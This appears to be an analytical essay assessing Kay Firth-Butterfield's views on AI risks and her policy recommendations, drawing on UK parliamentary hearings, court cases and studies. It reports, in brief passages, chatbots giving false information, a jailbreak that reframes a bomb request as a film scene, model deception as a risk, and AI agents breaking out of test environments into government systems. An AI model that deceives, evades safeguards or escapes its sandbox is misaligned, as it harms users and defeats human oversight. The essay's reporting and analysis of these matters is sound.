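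Forged evidence is harder to catch than a fake citation. Anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in a minute, but exposing a deepfaked medical report may take a call to the hospital or an expert's examination of the file. Firth-Butterfield cites a single such report, which one of her colleagues found in a personal injury case. One case shows that this happens, but not how often, and since successful forgeries stay hidden, nobody is likely to have a good estimate soon.

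The invented football match that Baroness Kennedy raised at the hearing influenced an official decision. In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police supported a ban on fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv attending a match at Aston Villa. Its intelligence report referred to an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham, which never took place. The chief constable told MPs that the force had found the match through a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected himself, saying it had come from Microsoft's Copilot, and he retired that month.

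The training that Firth-Butterfield recommended to the committee might have prompted an officer to look up the fixture. But a review by the police inspectorate also found confirmation bias in the force's handling of the ban, and people tend not to check an answer they wanted.

### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva Conventions

Firth-Butterfield told The Innovator that the world will need a new Geneva Convention because the existing one "does not cover autonomous weapons". No treaty has a rule written specifically for these weapons, but that alone does not put them outside the law.

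The laws of war mostly regulate what fighters do, whatever weapons they use. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants. They must also take precautions to reduce civilian harm and call off an attack if the harm they expect is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who sends an autonomous drone into a crowded market breaks these rules, just as one who shells it does.

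Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is a useful check, but each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, although the American military reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Autonomous weapons are also hard to review because their behaviour depends on their surroundings and a software update may change it after approval.

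According to *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, the law applies to these weapons, but existing rules "do not hold all the answers" and states disagree about what limits follow from them. Part of the difficulty is that the law requires human judgements about a particular situation, and someone who launches a weapon that will choose its own target hours later cannot know whether a school bus will be near that target. In a factsheet, the ICRC (2026) adds that militaries are loosening constraints on where they use such weapons and against what. It wants binding rules that prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, and it has argued since 2021 for banning those designed to target people. Firth-Butterfield's conclusion therefore has strong support, although her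 reason for it is too simple.

Governments took a step in that direction on 21 November 2026. They met in Geneva under a separate treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has already produced a ban on blinding lasers. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding.

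The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Some observers want willing states to negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty against landmines. Those states would probably agree on stronger rules, but without several of the countries that make the weapons.

A new convention would also not cover the use of military-grade autonomous weapons in civil policing, which Firth-Butterfield told CEO Monthly she fears. The laws of war apply only in armed conflict, so limits on police weapons would have to come from human rights law and each country's own legislation.

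### Surveillance, persuasion and elections

Firth-Butterfield listed pervasive surveillance "even in democratic states" first among the risks she described to CEO Monthly. She also mentioned a passage in the book about how Hitler could have used AI. The comparison makes the danger vivid, but democracies have courts, and the best-documented British case involves a court.

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in public places in 2017. Cameras scanned passing faces, and software compared them with a watchlist. By one estimate, the system scanned half a million faces over about fifty deployments, nearly all belonging to people the police were not looking for. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the force after its cameras had probably scanned him twice, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal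 ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. It had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

*Bridges* supports Firth-Butterfield's claim that democracies use this kind of surveillance, and it shows that a citizen can win a case against it. The court found fault with the rules, not with facial recognition itself, and British police forces have kept using it under revised policies. Whether surveillance becomes "pervasive" now depends largely on how many cameras they deploy, which the ruling does not limit.

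CEO Monthly's interviewer says that the book also explores AI's role in politics, though Firth-Butterfield's answer doesn't mention elections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot can change people's minds. They had 900 Americans debate social and political questions online, each against a randomly assigned opponent, either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the person, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that people would move towards its side by 81% compared with a human opponent. If a human had an even chance of shifting someone, GPT-4's chance would be about 64%. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage.

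The experiment shows that personal data helps a chatbot to persuade, which is a good reason to care who holds the data. It does not show that chatbots can swing an election, although GPT-4's successors are probably more persuasive. The participants had agreed to take part in a debate, and the researchers measured their opinions straight afterwards, whereas voters can close the chat window and also hear from the other side.

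Chatbots can also affect an election by giving voters wrong information, even without persuading anyone. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that in October 2026, before the American midterms, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers a third of the time, Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's answers. An error about a polling place or deadline can keep someone from voting, and unlike a lawyer who cites an invented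 case, the voter may not find out until it is too late to correct it.

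## Recommendations for companies, governments and the public

Firth-Butterfield gave her fullest public list of recommendations at the Joint Committee on Human Rights' hearing in January 2026, two days after the book came out. The committee of MPs and peers wanted to know whether British law protects human rights from AI. The other witnesses were James Drayson, who runs the London AI company Locai Labs, and Iulian Serban, a research director at LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to build safer systems. The header of the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) dates the session to Wednesday 14 January 2025, but that day was a Tuesday, and the committee's inquiry page gives the correct year.

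### Companies

Firth-Butterfield wants a senior executive to take responsibility for a company's use of AI, and boards to include people who understand it. An independent advisory board should review each system before the company uses it. According to Salmon, the book also treats escalation routes as part of governance, so that staff know where to take a problem. If fraud software wrongly freezes a bank customer's account, the branch can blame the software and the software team can blame the data, and the account stays frozen until somebody has the authority to unfreeze it.

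An advisory board is only useful if it can delay a launch. Serban told the committee about an engineer at a leading AI company who warned that a new model was failing its tests. His boss told him to release it anyway. Serban named neither the engineer nor the company, so the story is hard to check, but a board that could only advise would have made no difference. Firth-Butterfield sits on boards and advisory boards herself, so she has both experience of them and an interest in companies having more of them.

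Firth-Butterfield's most useful advice is probably that companies should write down what performance they will accept before they buy a system. A bank might require a chatbot to give wrong answers to no more than one in 200 questions about fees. If the bank tries 600 typical questions and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the chatbot meets the limit. Twenty questions would be too few, because a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time would still answer them all correctly about one time in eight. The bank would also need to repeat the test, since suppliers update their models and customers ask new things. She therefore wants continuous checks instead of occasional reviews.

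She also advises companies not to use generative AI where "plain old AI" would do. A program that sorts invoices into fixed categories can't invent a court case, although it can put an invoice in the wrong category. Staff need training for both kinds of AI, and companies need to limit what AI agents can do. She did not tell the committee what those limits should be, but an agent that handles refunds might, for example, have a maximum payment and no permission to delete records.

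Much of this list suits the large companies she advises. A firm with ten employees has no spare executive or advisory board, but it can still put one person in charge and test a product before paying for it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Firth-Butterfield told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Air Canada had been in court "for not constraining its agents". In the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about fares in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian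 dollars, including interest and fees.

The chatbot sold no ticket and changed no record, so it was not an AI agent in the usual sense. Lawyers also call anyone who acts on a company's behalf its agent, and Firth-Butterfield may have had that meaning in mind. But limits on the actions software can take would not have corrected a false statement about fares. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the airline may well have been using older technology, in which case avoiding generative AI would not have prevented the error.

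The case is better evidence for her view that companies must check what their systems tell customers. English courts would probably agree with the tribunal. The law firm TLT (2026), summarising a statement from the legal technology body LawtechUK, says businesses are likely to be responsible for what their customer chatbots say.

### Governments

Firth-Butterfield told the committee that protecting the public would take legislation, a regulator and an ombudsman, though she admitted that this was "probably clutching at straws". The regulator would investigate and fine companies. An ombudsman usually settles individual complaints free of charge, which matters to people who can't afford a lawyer.

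She also wants the developers of foundation models to be held responsible for the damage they cause. At present claimants have to argue this case by case, and settlements such as Character.AI's leave the legal question open. TLT points out that a developer that issues updates to fix known risks may strengthen the argument that it owes users a duty of care, so some developers might prefer to fix less. Parliament could remove that incentive by legislating that the duty applies whether or not a developer issues updates.

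Firth-Butterfield opposes making AI a legal person because it is not sentient, cannot appear in court and probably has no money to pay damages. The first two reasons are weak, because a limited company isn't sentient either and appears in court through its lawyers. The third is much stronger, because if the law treated a chatbot as a person, its owner could leave the victim to sue a chatbot with no money. Air Canada tried something similar when it suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the idea.

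Firth-Butterfield suggests labels, like those on food, for AI models that the public uses. The idea comes from her time at the World Economic Forum, where she ran the Smart Toy Awards for two years. The awards went to AI toys whose makers had met certain criteria in producing them. Awards are easier to run than labels because makers choose to enter and nobody has to assess the rest of the market. A food label also describes contents that any laboratory can measure and that stay the same after purchase, whereas a chatbot can change with every update. For a talking toy like Gabbo, the label would have to reflect tests of its conversation as well as how it was made, and it would need an expiry date.

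### Schools, workplaces and the public

Firth-Butterfield told the committee that warnings on forms would not be enough, because people also need AI literacy to understand them. She wants schools to add a module on responsible use to their lessons on how to use AI tools, and employers to cover AI in existing mandatory training. Serban agreed and would start teaching AI literacy in primary school.

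Firth-Butterfield's suggestion to include AI bias in harassment training, because bias "is essentially harassment", needs more care. English law treats harassment as unwanted conduct that violates someone's dignity or creates a hostile environment. A hiring program that ranks women lower is more likely to be discrimination. Staff who learn to look for offensive behaviour may miss it, so they would need to learn to compare results between groups.

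The EU already requires companies that supply or use AI to give their staff an adequate level of AI literacy, under a rule in its 2024 AI Act that took effect in February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this rule with a duty on governments to encourage AI literacy. Literacy also offers limited protection, because even an expert cannot question a decision without knowing that AI was involved.

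### From disclosure to remedy

Disclosure is central to Firth-Butterfield's recommendations. She told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people need to know when AI is in use, and that they cannot have an effective remedy unless they know they have been harmed. Someone who wants to challenge a decision may need to know both.

Firth-Butterfield wants job application forms to include the notice "Your application will be reviewed by AI". Without it, a 56-year-old bookkeeper whose application is rejected by AI software before anyone reads her CV will probably assume that somebody else was better. The notice would let her ask how the employer used AI. Firth-Butterfield also wants people to consent to the use of AI, but consent means little if the only alternative is not to apply. A right to have a person reconsider the application would help applicants more.

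The bookkeeper then needs a reason for the rejection. Serban suggested showing applicants the model's chain of thought, the text some models write to work through a problem before answering. He conceded that it "may or may not be accurate". The model might write that she lacked recent experience when the year she left school had actually lowered her score. Some screening programs produce only a score, so there is no reasoning to show.

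Even an accurate reason for a rejection may not reveal discrimination, which often shows only when somebody compares many applicants. If the software accepted 200 of 1,000 applicants under fifty and 60 of 600 older ones, the rates would be 20% and 10%. The bookkeeper sees only one rejection, while the employer or its supplier has the figures, if they kept records. Continuous checks would produce those records. A regulator with powers to investigate could demand them and find the pattern without waiting for a complaint, so remedy wouldn't depend entirely on what each applicant knows.

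The difference in rates would not prove discrimination, because the older applicants might have had different qualifications. Under the Equality Act 2010, the burden of proof moves to the employer once a claimant shows facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) recommends a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination. Reversing the burden would help most if it applied before the bookkeeper obtained the employer's figures, since getting them is the hardest part.

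Finally, someone has to put things right, but the employer may blame the supplier, which may blame the developer of the underlying model. Clear liability rules would save the bookkeeper from having to work out who is responsible, and an ombudsman might resolve her complaint without a tribunal. By then the job will probably have gone to someone else, so she may get only compensation or a fair chance at the next vacancy.

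### Declarations, insurance and notices

Firth-Butterfield would like companies to declare publicly what they are doing about responsible AI, under a law similar to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. That Act requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million that do business in the UK to publish a yearly statement on slavery in their operations and supply chains. She described her idea as a "carrot and stick", but the Act puts very little pressure on companies. A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. The government can ask a court to order a missing statement, but the Act sets no fine for failing to publish one. In 2019 an independent review for the government estimated that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying.

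Firth-Butterfield could reply that a company's board must approve the statement and a director must sign it, so senior people have to think about the subject once a year. An AI law could keep that requirement, add fines, and specify what the statement must include, such as test results and the number of complaints. Without such figures, readers would have only the company's description of itself.

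Firth-Butterfield's more ambitious suggestion is compulsory insurance, which she thinks may be "the fastest way of slowing down" while people consider human rights. Actuaries would assess the risks, and insurers would charge more for risky uses and refuse to cover the worst. But they may also refuse to cover many other uses. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from business policies.

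Insurers have a particular difficulty with AI because many companies rely on the same few models. If 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a £50,000 loss, and the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, nearly always between 70 and 130, costing around £5 million. If all the losses come from one fault in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in most years and £500 million in a bad one. The average cost is the same, but a £500 million loss in one year could ruin the insurer.

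In 2025, however, the startup Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from chatbots that malfunction. A government could start with uses where the losses are easy to measure and cover extreme losses itself, as some do for nuclear accidents. Insurance would still do little for rejected applicants like the bookkeeper. Few of them make a claim, so the harm to them would hardly affect the premium.

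Serban raised the main objection to disclosure at the hearing. He feared that people would click past AI notices, as they have learned to do with cookie notices. He wanted companies to make sure people understand the notices, but said he did not know how.

New York City's experience suggests that employers may not post required notices. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to tell candidates and publish a bias audit. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell because the law gives employers considerable freedom to decide whether it applies to them.

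Notices can work even if most people ignore them, because one curious applicant, journalist or trade union may be enough to start an investigation that helps everyone else. People have little reason to read about AI while filling in a form, but much more reason to after being rejected. An employer could put the notice in the rejection letter, with the name of someone who will review the decision.

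### Current law and the committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its final report on 14 September 2026, after ten public sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Several of its conclusions are close to Firth-Butterfield's, and existing EU law addresses some of the same issues.

| Subject | EU law | UK law | Committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | People must know when they are talking to a chatbot, or when high-risk AI helps to decide about them | Specific safeguards for significant decisions that a machine makes alone | A duty to state when AI with significant effects is in use, and how |
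| Regulator | National authorities and a European AI Office | Several regulators, with no single body to coordinate them | One independent body with power to punish wrongdoing |
| Developers | Safety duties, and product liability that extends to software | Mainly general rules such as negligence and contract | Due diligence at every stage of the supply chain |
| Bans | Certain uses, including emotion recognition at work | No equivalent | Certain uses, and very powerful AI that risks widespread harm |

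Some of the EU's rules on AI have not yet taken effect. The EU classes AI for screening job applicants as high-risk, and the duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026. In 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new product liability rules, which cover injury and property damage but not an unfair rejection by an employer.

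British law has a gap that would affect the bookkeeper. Its safeguards for automated decisions, including a right to human intervention, apply only where no person has taken a meaningful part in the decision. An employer might argue that a recruiter who approved the software's list in a few seconds had taken a meaningful part. But the announcement of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) says the "mere presence" of a human is not enough.

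The committee also objects to AI developers passing liability to the companies that use their products. Firth-Butterfield warned in The Innovator that businesses which use AI badly can go under, even if their suppliers are too big to fail. The committee goes further than she does by proposing that systems with a high risk of harming human rights should need approval before anyone could supply or use them (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The new regulator it proposes would take complaints about AI, as an ombudsman does, but would need further powers to settle individual claims.

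The committee's summary does not mention compulsory insurance, product labels or declarations modelled on the Modern Slavery Act. It also doesn't name any witnesses, and because so many people gave evidence, its points of agreement with Firth-Butterfield do not prove that she influenced the result.

The government had until 14 November to respond. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, ten campaigners and experts told the Prime Minister that no response had appeared. Ministers had promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but Rijo notes that no bill followed. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness expected the promised legislation to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

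### Safeguards inside the models

Firth-Butterfield left the safety of foundation models largely to the other witnesses. Serban described four risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as deception, leaks of private data, and harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence. Firth-Butterfield agreed that all four need good guardrails and had nothing to add.

Serban explained why the usual guardrails are fragile. A developer notices that its model will explain how to build a bomb and adds a rule against it. Users then ask for a realistic film scene about someone building a bomb, so the developer adds another rule. He compared this to mending an endless roof with duct tape. LawZero is developing its own guardrail, so he has a stake in this criticism, but his recommendations do not depend on that product. He wants independent auditors to examine training data and developers'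 internal processes, and he wants the law to protect employees who report problems.

Drayson was more optimistic about correcting models after their initial training. His company, Locai Labs, retrained a Chinese model and reduced its measured censorship from 50% to 10%. The company wrote the test itself, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

A company that follows all of Firth-Butterfield's advice can test a model on its own questions, but it still can't fully examine the model because the developer controls the training data and the records of earlier failures. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies gaps in British regulation, including a lack of powers to examine models and stop dangerous ones. It cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

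The human rights committee's proposed ban would cover artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks) where it risks very serious harm or could escape human control. Regulators would have to judge that risk before anyone built the system, which would be very difficult without access to the developers' work. Firth-Butterfield's views on such a ban are unclear. Her ninth chapter is about the future of humanity and AI, but she skips it when she describes the book to The Innovator, and at the hearing she discussed only the kinds of AI that companies already use.
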